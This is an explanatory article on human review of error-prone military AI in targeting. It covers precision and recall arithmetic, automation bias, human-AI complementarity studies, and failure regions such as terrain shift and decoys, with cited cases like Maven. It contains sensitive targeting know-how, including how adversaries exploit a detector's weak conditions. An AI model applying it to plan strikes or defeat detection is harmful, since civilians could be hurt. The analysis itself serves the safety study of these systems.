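# Human-in-the-loop workflows for using imperfect AI in military operations

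## The tools, the people and the vocabulary of error

In a human-in-the-loop workflow, software does part of a task and a person must approve its output before anyone acts on it. Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) in such workflows to find vehicles in drone video, rank possible targets and draft plans. The software makes mistakes, and these can kill people. If a program labels a farm lorry as a rocket launcher and nobody notices, forces may fire a missile at it. Militaries use the software anyway, largely because their satellites, drones and radars collect more material than analysts can look through. The person approving the output is supposed to catch the errors. How well that works depends on what the software does, where in the chain of decisions its output arrives, and which kind of mistake it tends to make.

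### Three kinds of system

The term "military AI" covers systems that have little in common. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) argues that people should drop the label wherever they can, because an objection to one type of system often does not apply to another. Three types matter for human review.

Perception tools detect or label objects in sensor data such as drone video, satellite images or radar. MetaConstellation, a data platform from the American company Palantir, contains computer-vision models that detect and track vehicles, structures and changes in terrain. The US military's Maven Smart System also includes perception tools. Their output is a marked spot in an image and a word such as "tank", so a person still has to work out what the tank is doing there and whether it matters.

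Decision-support systems go a step further by gathering information and suggesting assessments or actions, which a human accepts or rejects. According to *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025), a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, such a system can flag relevant information, forecast events such as enemy troop movements, or recommend a course of action, such as nominating a target. Israel's Gospel is an example. Wood and colleagues describe it as using drone footage, intercepted communications and surveillance data to locate and evaluate buildings, tunnels and other structures as possible targets. Israel maintains that a human operator must approve every attack. Militaries have had decision-support software since the 1970s, when programmers wrote its rules by hand. Current versions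 learn patterns from data, and engineers have few good methods for predicting when those patterns will fail.

Autonomous weapon systems select and engage targets on their own once someone has activated them. The American long-range anti-ship missile LRASM, for example, can pick a particular ship out of a group. People still decide what it should attack, but they do so before launch and in general terms, such as a type of ship in a given area. More recently, manufacturers in Ukraine have sold modules that let a drone finish its attack alone if jamming cuts the link to the pilot. Autonomy does not require AI, and some writers count the landmine as an autonomous weapon.

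Real products often combine these kinds of tool. In *Not Oracles of the Battlefield*, Probasco, Burtell and colleagues (2024) reviewed mostly American decision-support products and found that vendors often sell one tool for mapping the enemy's forces, planning operations and predicting outcomes. The different kinds also use each other's outputs. If a perception tool passes a wrong detection to the system that ranks targets, the error carries over into the ranking, with no sign of where it came from.

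The distinction is still worth keeping because errors lead to harm in different ways. Blanchard and Bruun give the example of a machine that mistakes a civilian for a combatant. An autonomous weapon will attack that civilian unless something prevents it, whereas a decision-support system that makes the same mistake harms nobody until a person believes the output and acts on it. Safety with perception tools and decision support therefore depends on what that person does, so it helps to know who the person is.

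### The targeting cycle

The targeting cycle is the series of steps in which a force finds a possible target, identifies it, approves a strike, carries it out and assesses the result. Each force describes the cycle in its doctrine, the written principles and procedures for using its people and equipment. NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* (2021) divides the cycle into six phases: the commander's guidance, target development, an analysis of the available weapons and other means, the commander's decision, execution, and assessment. For targets that appear at short notice, units can run a faster sequence within that cycle, which NATO lists as find, fix, track, target, engage, exploit and assess.

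Before anyone sees a suspected rocket launcher parked beside a barn, the commander has set objectives and said what kinds of target serve them, and the staff keep a no-strike list of protected places. Legal advisers should take part from this stage on. AI has little role at this stage, and Blanchard and Bruun regard its use in setting operational goals as more an aspiration than a reality.

The first step is to find the launcher. An image analyst, an intelligence specialist who studies drone video and satellite pictures, may spot it unaided. If the analyst has a perception tool, the software scans the footage first and the analyst reviews what it flags. This is the first AI output in the cycle, and it already affects the result by influencing which objects a human looks at.

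The next step is to fix the target, which means establishing what it is and exactly where it is. Specialists measure the coordinates, while an intelligence officer compares the image with other sources, such as intercepted radio traffic. Their aim is what NATO calls positive identification, a reasonable certainty about the object's function and location that makes it a valid military objective. A perception tool is good at locating an object but gives only a clue to its function, because the label "rocket launcher" can be correct for a working launcher, a burnt-out one and perhaps a good decoy. Sensors then track the object, and the staff watch how civilians come and go around it.

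If there is time, the launcher goes through formal vetting. Intelligence staff build a target folder and check that the material in it is accurate. Operations staff lead the validation, which checks whether the target fits the commander's aims and the law, and whether the sources are credible. A board chaired by the commander and supported by operations, intelligence and legal staff can then add the launcher to a target list. At this stage, decision-support systems nominate candidate targets and rank them by priority.

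The legal adviser reviews whether an attack would be lawful and can ask for more intelligence before giving an opinion. Certified analysts estimate the likely harm to civilians and civilian buildings. The decision belongs to a commander, not to the adviser or the analysts. The commander holds what the doctrine calls target engagement authority and may delegate it if the rules permit. NATO likewise intends the damage estimate, a formal method that long predates current AI, to "aid and not replace" the commander's judgement. Once the commander has approved the strike, a crew carries it out, but should cancel it if the target turns out not to be military. Afterwards intelligence staff assess the damage, sometimes with AI help. If they rely on the same images and software as before, they can repeat the original mistake and count it as a success.

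How much of this happens depends on the time available. In deliberate targeting, staff work through lists of known targets in advance. In dynamic targeting, they deal with targets that come up during the current period of operations, usually 24 hours. They still have to develop and validate a target nobody expected, but they must do it faster.

On paper, an image analyst, an intelligence officer, a legal adviser, a damage analyst and a commander all review the target before anyone fires, but this may be closer to one check than five on whether it is a launcher. The legal adviser, the damage analyst and the commander all assume that it is, unless one of them goes back to the footage. If the label is wrong and the image analyst let it through, the later reviewers can all do their jobs competently and still approve an attack on a lorry.

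### In, on and out of the loop

The common shorthand for a person's role in these workflows is "the loop", a term from control engineering. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) traces it to a 1965 review for NASA that sorted control systems into those with a human in the loop and those without. *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Scharre and Horowitz, 2015) gives the three versions now in general use. With a human in the loop, the machine does its part, then waits for a person's input before it continues. With a human on the loop, the machine acts by itself while a person monitors it and can step in. With a human out of the loop, the machine acts and the person cannot intervene.

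With a person in the loop, the system doesn't strike unless that person acts, while with a person on the loop, it strikes unless the person stops it. A tired or overloaded operator who fails to act may therefore hold up a valid strike in the first arrangement and let a mistaken one go ahead in the second.

Two of these labels can apply to one system at once. A "fire and forget" missile guides itself after launch. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress, classes such missiles as "human in the loop" because an operator has chosen the target. That label is right for choosing the target, but the missile steers itself while homing in, and if the operator has no way to call it back, the human is out of the loop for that step. This is why Scharre and Horowitz hold that calling a machine autonomous is meaningless until one names the task. Their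 list of tasks in a single engagement includes finding and identifying potential targets, selecting among them, timing the shot, homing and detonation. A person may do some of these while the machine does the rest.

Even for the same arrangement, people disagree about whether the human is on the loop or out of it. The US Air Force is developing uncrewed aircraft that would fly alongside a crewed fighter. A former Air Force secretary said the fighter's pilot would be "calling plays". Some would place that pilot on the loop, but DiNapoli notes that Anders Fogh Rasmussen, a former NATO secretary general, considers humans out of the loop if they give only the initial order. The label can also depend on a system's setting. Blanchard and Bruun cite the Patriot air-defence system, which in manual mode fires on an operator's action and in "auto-fire" mode fires by itself.

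DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, concludes that the Defense Department should stop using the loop to judge AI, partly because the term sets no threshold for how much the human must contribute. (The department's directive on autonomy in weapons does not require a human in the loop anyway, as Horowitz (2025) pointed out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*.) Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) make a similar complaint about civilian systems in *Humanwashing*. In everyday speech, we keep a colleague "in the loop" by informing them, without expecting them to do anything, whereas in an engineer's control loop, instructions flow back to the machine and change what it does. A vendor or an agency that refers vaguely to a human in the loop can therefore keep someone informed while taking credit for letting them change what the machine does.

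These are good objections to treating the label as a guarantee, but it is still usable as a description if the writer specifies which step it refers to. Readers then know that a person must approve that step, though not what the person can see, how long they have to decide or how often they refuse.

### Counting errors

A tool that looks for targets can go wrong in two ways. A false alarm is a report of a target that is not there or is something else. Many authors call it a false positive. A miss, or false negative, is a real target that the tool fails to report. Two measures go with them. Precision is the share of the tool's reports that are correct, and recall is the share of real targets that the tool reports. (Precision in this sense has nothing to do with precision weapons, which are weapons that land close to where someone aimed them.)

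Suppose a drone films 1,000 vehicles, of which 40 are rocket launchers, and two tools go through the same footage. The numbers are hypothetical.

| | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|
| Launchers reported | 36 | 16 |
| Launchers not reported (misses) | 4 | 24 |
| Other vehicles reported as launchers (false alarms) | 24 | 4 |
| Other vehicles rightly passed over | 936 | 956 |
| Precision | 36 of 60 = 60% | 16 of 20 = 80% |
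| Recall | 36 of 40 = 90% | 16 of 40 = 40% |
| Accuracy | 97.2% | 97.2% |

Accuracy here is the share of all 1,000 vehicles that a tool got right. Both tools made 28 errors, so they are equally accurate, but they make different kinds of errors. Tool A finds nearly all the launchers, though four in ten of its reports point at something else. Tool B's reports are right four times out of five, and it misses 24 launchers. Most people would want A for warning a base of incoming fire. B is less dangerous for choosing what to bomb without much further checking, but one in five of its reports would still be wrong. A and B could be the same software at two settings, since lowering the confidence required for a report usually catches more real targets and produces more false alarms.

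The accuracy figure does not show any of this because most vehicles are not launchers, and ignoring any of those counts as correct. A program that never reported a launcher would be 96% accurate on this footage.

The figures also depend on where the force uses the tool. If tool A is moved to a district where only 4 vehicles in 1,000 are launchers, and it still finds 90% of them and mislabels 2.5% of the other vehicles, it will produce about 25 false alarms for every 3 or 4 correct reports. Precision falls from 60% to about 13%, but accuracy rises slightly, to 97.5%, so a commander who knew only the accuracy figure would think the tool had improved.

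Many tools attach a confidence score to each report, which could help a reviewer decide which reports to check most carefully. That works only if the scores are well calibrated, meaning that they match how often the tool is right. For example, about 80% of the reports it marks as 80% certain should be correct.

The two kinds of error also differ in whether a reviewer can correct them. Someone who checks every report from tool A will see all 24 false alarms and can reject them, but won't see the 4 misses. To find those, someone has to search the footage the tool didn't flag, which is the work the tool was meant to save. Adding an approval step at the end of the process therefore doesn't catch misses, however careful the reviewer is.

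Analysts can do little about a tool's error rates once they are using it, but a force can still design the workflow around it. Requiring human approval for every strike does not guarantee that the tool's errors are handled. At a minimum, the workflow must stop false alarms before they lead to strikes and provide another way to find what the tool missed. Reviewers also need the evidence, time and standing to disagree with the tool, because people tend to follow a machine's wrong advice, a habit called automation bias.

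## Why an error-prone tool can still be worth using

People who defend the use of imperfect tools usually argue that analysts make mistakes without AI too, so a force should compare the tool with what its analysts achieve now rather than with perfection. They also argue that checking a report takes less time than searching for the same object from scratch, and that people and machines tend to go wrong on different cases, so together they can do better than either alone.

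A 2021 US Army test seems to fit this argument closely. Colonel Joe O'Callaghan, who led AI-enabled targeting for the 18th Airborne Corps, described it at an online event that October. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *In DOD Experiments, Target Identification Gets Faster, More Accurate With AI*, algorithms narrowed down the data before analysts vetted the results. The AI alone scored 44% and analysts alone about 85%, while analysts whom the AI had "tipped" where to look scored over 95%. The work took about an hour instead of more than 320 minutes.

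These figures are five years old, so they are weak evidence of how accurate current tools are. They are also hard to interpret, because the magazine calls the 44% and 85% "precision", but O'Callaghan spoke of the ability "to identify what to look for", which sounds more like recall. If the AI found only 44% of the real targets, the analysts must also have searched places it hadn't flagged to find over 95% of them. If 44% of its reports were correct, the analysts only had to throw out nearly all the wrong ones. The magazine didn't describe the test protocol, including how many images, targets and analysts were involved or whether the same people worked with and without the AI. The test is a reason to take the argument seriously, but it isn't enough evidence on its own.

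### Comparing the tool with current practice

Rejecting a tool for its mistakes makes sense only if the alternative makes fewer. Unaided analysts fell about 15 points short of a perfect score in O'Callaghan's test, whatever the score measured. Allowing only near-perfect tools into the workflow would therefore hold software to a standard that existing staff don't meet.

To make this comparison, a force has to know how often its analysts and its software are wrong on the same kind of material, and often it doesn't. *Artificial Intelligence And War* (Kuntz, 2025), a think-tank report for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, found no indication that the US Defense Department had department-wide metrics for the accuracy of its AI, though some individual programmes had excellent ones. Without these figures, a force can only guess whether a tool is better than current practice.

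Comparing error rates can also be misleading, because a faster process may produce more reports. O'Callaghan said that AI was enabling the corps to do more targeting, as well as do it faster. Suppose that unaided analysts produce 100 reports, of which 15 are wrong. If a tool cuts the error rate to 5%, but the analysts use the time it saves to produce 500 reports, 25 will be wrong, which is ten more than before.

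The argument still holds, because a commander doesn't have to use the saved time to strike more targets. Staff could use it to check each report more thoroughly. Even if the number of errors does rise, a force under rocket fire may reasonably accept some extra false reports to find many more launchers, as long as someone catches the false reports before a strike. But a lower error rate doesn't prove that civilians suffer less harm, because harm also depends on the number of strikes.

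### Checking is quicker than searching

Good evidence supports the claim about speed. *Rapid broad area search and detection of Chinese surface-to-air missile sites* (Marcum, Davis and colleagues, 2017) compared searches of satellite images of south-eastern China with and without AI. Three analysts with some experience searched about 94,000 square kilometres by eye, taking 60 hours on average, and each found between 12 and 15 of the 16 missile sites. A neural network then scanned nearly the same area and produced a list of 2,079 candidate locations. Four people who had never analysed such images reviewed the list in about 42 minutes on average, or just over a second per candidate. They found 86% of the sites, compared with 85% for the unaided analysts, and in both groups about 95% of the reported sites were real.

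Only about 15 of the 2,079 candidates were real sites, a precision of less than 1%. The tool still saved more than 50 hours of an analyst's time because the novices could dismiss most wrong candidates at a glance. This was easier because a missile site is a ring of launch pads up to 250 metres across, and little else looks like one. Telling a rocket launcher from a lorry under trees takes longer, and the answer is less certain. The 42 minutes exclude about 13 hours of computer processing, but no analyst has to sit through that.

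These results are hard to reconcile with a rule of thumb from automation research that an aid becomes useful at about 70% reliability. *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics* (2024) cites that threshold and describes a simulated threat detector that was 62% reliable, meaning that it classified 62 of 100 cases correctly. It caught 8 of the 10 threats and raised 36 false alarms, for a recall of 80% and a precision of 18%. It could still be useful to an analyst who can dismiss a false alarm in a second, but a driver who has to stop the vehicle at every alarm would probably switch it off. No single threshold can cover both uses, because the disruption from a false alarm depends on what the user has to do in response.

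Some outputs take much longer to check, and a person can't check others at all. *From Reliability to Fit* (Pfaff, 2026), a commentary from the US Army War College, contrasts software that identifies enemy vehicles with software that drafts plans or predicts what the enemy intends. An operator can, at least in principle, find out whether a vehicle has been labelled correctly. Nobody can check a forecast at the time they have to act on it, and even afterwards a failed plan may have been the best one available. A reviewer can still check the facts that went into a plan, such as whether a bridge is standing. To judge whether a target belongs third in a ranking, the reviewer also has to look at the targets below it, which takes up much of the time the tool saved. The argument that AI saves time is therefore strongest for perception tools and weakest for decision-support systems that plan or predict.

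A faster search can also miss more sites. In the missile-site experiment, the neural network detected one site with 99.999% confidence, but a later processing step discarded it as an isolated detection. The two experienced analysts and four novices who reviewed the list all missed that site. All three analysts who searched by eye had found it.

### Different mistakes and shared ones

People made errors in that experiment too. One of the ten search areas contained four sites. Each unaided analyst missed at least one, while all six reviewers found all four. The machine and the people could make up for each other's errors because they did not fail on the same sites.

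This pattern also appears outside satellite imagery. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) gave people and AI models 3,957 questions like those that arise in overseeing AI, such as whether an agent's plan was unsafe. Groups of three people, answering by vote, got 62.5% right, and an AI model got 65.3%. They often succeeded on different questions, so someone who always knew which to believe would have scored 78.0%. In medicine, the Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of over 40,000 diagnoses, in which mixed groups of people and AI models were more accurate than groups of only people or only AI models, because people and AI models made different errors.

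But a reviewer in a military workflow usually sees the machine's answer before forming an opinion. Shi and colleagues found that people corrected fewer of an AI's errors when they saw its suggestions. On questions that the AI got wrong when it answered alone, people were right 36.7% of the time without help and 20.6% after seeing a list of its candidate answers. When the AI instead split up the question and filled in most of the parts, people's accuracy fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. The researchers caution that they compared conditions and did not isolate the cause. Still, the results suggest that seeing the machine's answer makes a reviewer's judgment more like the machine's, which makes a second opinion less useful.

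The software and the analyst can also both be wrong without influencing each other. Both may mistake an inflatable decoy for a real launcher, because they rely on the same picture of an object built to look like one. Statisticians call errors positively correlated if one party is more likely than usual to be wrong when the other is.

Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, worked out how much correlation a careful person can tolerate. In their model, a person and an AI each get a noisy reading of some unknown quantity. The person knows how good their own reading is and how the two readings vary together, but not how closely the AI's reading follows the truth. If the two sets of errors have zero or negative correlation, and the AI's reading has at least some minimum connection with the truth, the person can give it a little weight and be sure of doing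 better on average. If the errors have a positive correlation, that guarantee survives only when

c < a × n

where c is the largest plausible covariance between the person's errors and the AI's, a is the smallest plausible covariance between the AI's reading and the truth, and n is the share of the variation in the person's readings that is noise. (Covariance measures how far two quantities move together.) A skilled analyst has a small n, so even a slight tendency to share the machine's errors can void the guarantee. The analyst might still gain from the tool but couldn't count on it. When Byun and Wilder compared real forecasts by people with those of language models, the errors had a positive correlation.

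Overlap between what the person and the AI know does more harm if the person doesn't notice it. Suppose an analyst sees a long tube on a vehicle and half suspects a launcher. The software reports a launcher because of the same tube. The analyst treats the report as independent evidence and becomes nearly certain, despite having learned nothing new. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) call this mistake correlation neglect and model its effects in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*. If the person and the AI know mostly different things, the person gains from the AI's advice despite the mistake. With a moderate overlap, advice from a weak AI makes decisions worse, and advice helps only once the AI is good enough. With a large overlap, it is always better to let either the person or the AI decide alone.

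In targeting, the obvious way to help a reviewer catch the software's mistakes is to provide information the software didn't have. An intercepted radio message or an image from a different kind of sensor may expose a decoy that the reviewer would miss by looking at the original image again.

### What a reviewer does to the error rates

In a hypothetical example, a force has images of 10,000 objects, of which 100 are real targets. Its detector has a recall of 90%, so it flags 90 of the targets and misses 10. It also flags 2% of the other 9,900 objects, which adds 198 false reports. Of its 288 reports, 31% are correct.

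A reviewer now checks all 288 reports. If the reviewer keeps 95% of the true reports and rejects 95% of the false ones, about 85 true reports and 10 false ones remain, and precision rises to about 90%. If the reviewer instead makes many of the same mistakes as the detector and rejects only 60% of the false reports, about 79 false reports remain, and precision is about 52%. The table also shows the result if the first reviewer looked at all 10,000 objects without the detector.

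| | Real targets reported | False reports | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector alone | 90 | 198 | 31% | 90% |
| Detector, then reviewer who rejects 95% of false reports | 85.5 | 9.9 | 90% | 85.5% |
| Detector, then reviewer who rejects 60% of false reports | 85.5 | 79.2 | 52% | 85.5% |
| Reviewer alone, all 10,000 objects | 95 | 495 | 16% | 95% |

The odds that an object is a target start at 1 to 99. The detector flags 90% of targets and 2% of other objects, so a flag multiplies the odds by 45, to about 0.45 to 1. The first reviewer passes 95% of true reports and 5% of false ones, so that person's approval multiplies the odds by 19, to about 8.6 to 1, which is a precision of 90%. The second reviewer passes 95% of true reports but also 40% of false ones, so the second approval is much weaker evidence than the first and multiplies the odds by less than 2.4.

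The calculation should use the rate at which analysts reject the detector's own mistakes. A force that tests its analysts on ordinary traffic may well find that they reject 95% of lorries, but that figure could overstate how well they will do on the 198 false reports. Those objects looked enough like a target for the detector to report them, and analysts will mistake some of them for targets too.

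Review improves precision but somewhat reduces recall. The reviewer never sees the 10 targets the detector misses and wrongly rejects four or five true reports, so the pair finds fewer targets than the detector alone. The pair also finds fewer than the 95 the reviewer would find alone, but that reviewer would have to give each of 10,000 objects the same attention as each of the 288 the detector flags. If there is time to review only 3,000 objects, chosen without guidance, the reviewer alone will find 28 or 29 targets, while the pair will find about 85. The practical case for these tools rests mostly on this shortage of time, and it is much weaker where an analyst can look at everything, as when guarding a single gate.

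### How pairs have done in experiments

The calculation assumes how the reviewer will behave, which experiments can measure. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each measured the person alone, the AI alone and the two together. This let them compare the pair with the person and with whichever of the two did better alone. They converted 370 results to a common scale, Hedges' g, which divides the difference between two average scores by the typical spread of scores.

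Human-AI pairs did better than people alone, with a medium-to-large effect size of 0.64. They did worse than the better of the two working alone, with an effect size of 0.23 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). So the AI usually helped the person, but on average it would have been better still to let the stronger of the two work alone.

The average combines gains on some tasks with losses on others. When people were better than the AI at a task, the pair did better than either alone, by 0.46. When the AI was better, the pair did worse than the AI alone, by 0.54. One research team used the same set-up for several tasks, with an AI that was right 73% of the time. People sorting pictures of birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. People trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, still below the AI's own 73%. Vaccaro and colleagues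 suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

The 2021 Army test resembles the bird example. Its analysts scored about twice as high as the AI, and a human-AI pair tends to beat both of its members when the human is the more accurate one. Judging by the experiments, if detectors become better than analysts at the same judgement, human review will start to lower average accuracy, which would weaken one of the main arguments for checking the tool.

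A force could still have good reasons to keep the human reviewer. Average accuracy counts every mistake equally, and Vaccaro and colleagues point out that people may be worth including if they prevent rare errors with severe consequences, such as a strike on a hospital. A force that won't let software approve targets should also care more about how human-AI pairs compare with people alone, and the pairs did well in that comparison. Their measured advantage may be somewhat too high, because the researchers found signs that journals had favoured studies in which the pair beat the person.

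These experiments also differ from a search of satellite images, in which the machine scans everything and the analyst judges only what it flags. In most of the experiments, the person and the AI each judged the whole case, and the person made the final decision. Only three divided the task in advance. Their average result was positive, at 0.22, but with so few experiments it could easily be chance. Many of the experiments also measured only accuracy, so they would not have measured time savings, the main benefit in the missile-site search.

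Later work still finds the shortfall. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that it disappeared when the 2024 researchers looked only at studies from 2022 and 2023, which could have meant that newer systems were easier to work with. But the 2024 team found it again in a much larger update, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), which covered 420 papers on generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. Pairs again beat people alone, by 0.53, but fell short of the better of the two by 0.35, though only 171 of the 1,955 results allowed that second comparison. Pairs did better on both measures when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task. This supports the way search tools divide the work, but only tentatively, because the researchers did not design that comparison to show cause and effect, AI agents did most of the reviewing, and the studies did not cover simple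 classifiers.

In laboratory experiments on signal detection, which are closer to watching a radar screen, people decide whether a faint signal is present, with or without an automated aid. Bartlett and McCarley, in *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, found that aids that were right 85% or 96% of the time improved people's performance, though recent studies had found that people with an aid fell well short of the best possible result. In *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, people worked with a fairly sensitive aid that also stated how certain it was. They used the combined information much less efficiently than pairs of people did, apparently because they gave the aid too little weight. In the experiment by Shi and colleagues, people seemed to give the AI too much weight when it was wrong. A person working with an aid can lose accuracy in both ways, so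 a force shouldn't expect the gains calculated from fixed rates.

### When the argument holds

A force can test whether its own tool is worth using despite its errors. The most direct way is to give two comparable groups of analysts the same images and time limit, let only one group use the tool, and count each group's missed targets and false reports. The test must include images in which the tool flagged nothing, or it will not reveal the targets the tool missed in them. If the group with the tool finds at least as many targets and makes fewer false reports, the tool is worth using for that job.

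The result depends heavily on how well reviewers reject the tool's mistakes. In the example with 10,000 objects, a commander who wants four out of five approved reports to be correct needs a reviewer who rejects about 89% of the false ones at working pace. *Task load dependent decision referrals for joint binary classification in human-automation teams* (2025) treated people's rates of correct detections and false alarms as varying with their workload, and measured them separately at different loads. A rejection rate measured under a light workload may therefore not apply during an offensive. It may also not hold after the tool improves. Pfaff reports the argument that AI can be most dangerous when it is most reliable, because people who rarely see it fail stop paying attention.

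The number of real targets matters just as much. If only 10 of the 10,000 objects are targets, the same detector and the same careful reviewer have a precision of about 46%, even though their error rates are unchanged. A workflow that was safe during a large armoured advance may therefore be unsafe a month later, when most of the launchers have left and the lorries are still there. As targets become scarcer, staff would need to trust each report less or ask for a second source before approving it.

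A force can reasonably accept the tool's misses if unaided analysts would have covered only a fraction of the images, but not if one missed launcher could destroy a base and people have time to look for it.

All of these rates also depend on the conditions under which they were measured. A detector that finds 90% of launchers in open desert may find a much smaller share in a forest or under snow, and a reviewer who knows only the overall average has no reason to search more carefully in those conditions.

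## Failure regions: where a tool breaks down and how that is found out

A failure region is a set of conditions, such as terrain, weather, sensor angle or target type, in which a tool errs much more often than it does on average. People must be able to recognise the conditions, for example forest under snow, before they know whether the tool is right, so "images the tool gets wrong" is not a failure region. The high error rate must also recur on new images from the same conditions, because the first result may have been due to chance.

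A failure region differs from other problems that can produce just as many errors. Random errors follow no pattern, so knowing the weather doesn't help predict them. A tool with low average accuracy may be equally bad everywhere. A software fault is a mistake in the code, such as a line that swaps two coordinates, and an engineer who finds the line can correct it. In a failure region, the code runs as intended, and the weakness is in what the model learned from its examples. *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025) separates a system's accuracy, meaning how likely it is to give an acceptable answer, from its bias, meaning whether its unacceptable answers have a persistent structure, such as a failure region.

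The average can hide it completely. In this hypothetical test, a tool labels vehicles in 1,000 images:

| Terrain | Images | Labelled correctly | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open desert | 700 | 672 | 96% |
| Towns | 200 | 188 | 94% |
| Forest | 100 | 40 | 40% |
| All terrain | 1,000 | 900 | 90% |

The tool scores 90% overall because only a tenth of the images show forest. If the force moves to a district where 70% of the images show forest, 20% towns and 10% desert, the same software will be right about 56% of the time.

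Real failure regions are rarely this tidy. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) compares learned software with aircraft. An aircraft's behaviour mostly changes smoothly within known limits of height and speed, and engineers know from physics to expect trouble near the speed of sound. They have no comparable theory for predicting where a learned model will fail. Learned models can be brittle, meaning that a very small change in the input can sharply alter the output, and the conditions that cause failure may be scattered among others that look ordinary.

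### Two American cases

In 2024 Bloomberg reported that Maven correctly identified objects about 60% of the time in tests, against 84% for human analysts working with the 18th Airborne Corps. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI that relays Bloomberg's figures, adds that the training data emphasised deserts and that the success rate dropped in other environments. This fits the pattern of a failure region, but the article doesn't give separate figures for each type of terrain, so the size of the drop is unclear. The 60% figure also depends on how much desert was in the tests, so it is a poor guide to Maven's accuracy elsewhere.

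The analysts' 84% is almost the same as the 85% Colonel O'Callaghan gave for the corps's unaided analysts in 2021, but the software's 60% is well above the 44% he gave for the AI. The detector may have improved, or the two tests may have used different images.

In the other case, an experimental US Air Force target-recognition program did well on data from a sensor looking for a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle. The Air Force then gave it data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly overhead. Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior Air Force intelligence official, said the program was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time" on the new data, but it was 90% confident in its answers. Defense One published his account in December 2021 as *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*.

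The 90% was the program's confidence when it was mostly wrong, not its score in the first test, which Simpson didn't give. The sensor and the number of missiles changed along with the angle, so the account doesn't show which of the three caused the errors. Simpson blamed the training data. For a human reviewer, the confidence is the more serious problem, because anyone who used it to decide which reports to check would have let most of the wrong ones through.

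Both cases are old by the standards of AI, and there is little public information about accuracy in 2025 and 2026. The available figures mostly measure speed. GZERO Media (2026), citing the Bloomberg journalist Katrina Manson, reports that Maven could process around 1,000 targets a day before it included language models and 5,000 afterwards, but these figures don't measure how many were correct. When Manson discussed her book on Maven with the Carnegie Endowment in 2026, the host, Jon Bateman, complained that the US government won't say how well such systems work. An interview with Manson in The Wire China covers Maven's move from desert campaigns to the South China Sea, where the background is water and many of the targets are ships. Current detectors are probably better than those of 2021, but public information doesn't show whether they still have the same weaknesses.

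In the DASH-2 exercise, US Air Force staff and AI tools each planned how to strike a set of targets with a given set of aircraft and weapons. People produced three plans in about 16 minutes and the AI tools produced ten in about eight seconds, according to a Breaking Defense (2025) report excerpted in ThreatBeat's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can*. Some of the AI's plans would not have worked. To use that speed safely, staff would need to know what the bad plans had in common, and the published figures don't show that.

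### Where failure regions come from

Most failure regions begin with a difference between the examples a model learned from and the inputs it later has to judge. Engineers call this distribution shift. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) divides it into several forms, three of which matter here. Below, x is the input, such as an image, y is the correct label, and p(y|x) is the probability of a label given the input.

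- **Covariate shift:** p(x) changes but p(y|x) stays the same. The images look different, though the same things are in them.
- **Label shift:** p(y) changes but p(x|y) stays the same. Launchers become rarer, for instance, but each one looks as it did before.
- **Concept shift:** p(y|x) changes. The same image now has a different correct answer.

Kuntz gives an example of covariate shift. Suppose engineers train a model to find Russian army camps using photographs of past exercises in a wooded region, all taken in winter when the trees were bare. If the Russians invade in spring, when the trees have leaves and the tanks are well camouflaged, the model may perform too poorly to help with targeting. A change of sensor angle, or heavier rain or fog than the designers planned for, has the same effect.

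In the earlier example, label shift made tool A's precision collapse when it moved to a district with few launchers. In another of Kuntz's examples, concept shift would occur if an enemy began carrying troops in school buses. The software would still label the buses correctly, but an analyst could no longer conclude that they were civilian. Kuntz also points out that a perfect detector of Russian tanks is of limited use on a battlefield where both sides drive them.

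Some targets are also rare in the training data. Developers of self-driving cars can photograph pedestrians from every angle and in all kinds of weather, but as Defense One's article notes, pictures of Chinese or Russian surface-to-air missiles are much harder to get. A military may have plenty of overhead imagery but very little of any other kind. Researchers increasingly add to these pictures with artificial images made from real ones, which can provide new angles and backgrounds but not details of the real weapon that nobody has photographed. The shortage also leaves developers with few spare images to test the tool.

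A tool can read an image correctly and still fail because of an outdated record. If a barracks has become a clinic, software that ranks targets from an old database will still list it as a barracks. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* describes ageing American target databases in connection with the strike on a school in Minab, Iran. This failure region consists of the places that have changed since their entries were last updated, and more training images won't shrink it.

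Enemies also cause failures through camouflage, decoys and false data. Unlike the weather, an enemy who learns where a detector is weak will try to operate there, so the error rate in war can be higher than any rate measured on a random sample of images.

Language models fail differently because they can invent a unit, a location or a source and describe it as fluently as a real one. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* reports such fabrications, usually called hallucinations, from military tests. Kuntz describes the errors of generative AI as random and would, for now, keep it out of networks that connect sensors to weapons. In practice the errors have some pattern, since models tend to invent more about obscure subjects than well-documented ones. A map of those conditions could therefore give an analyst some warning, but a reader can't tell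 from the text where the model has become unreliable.

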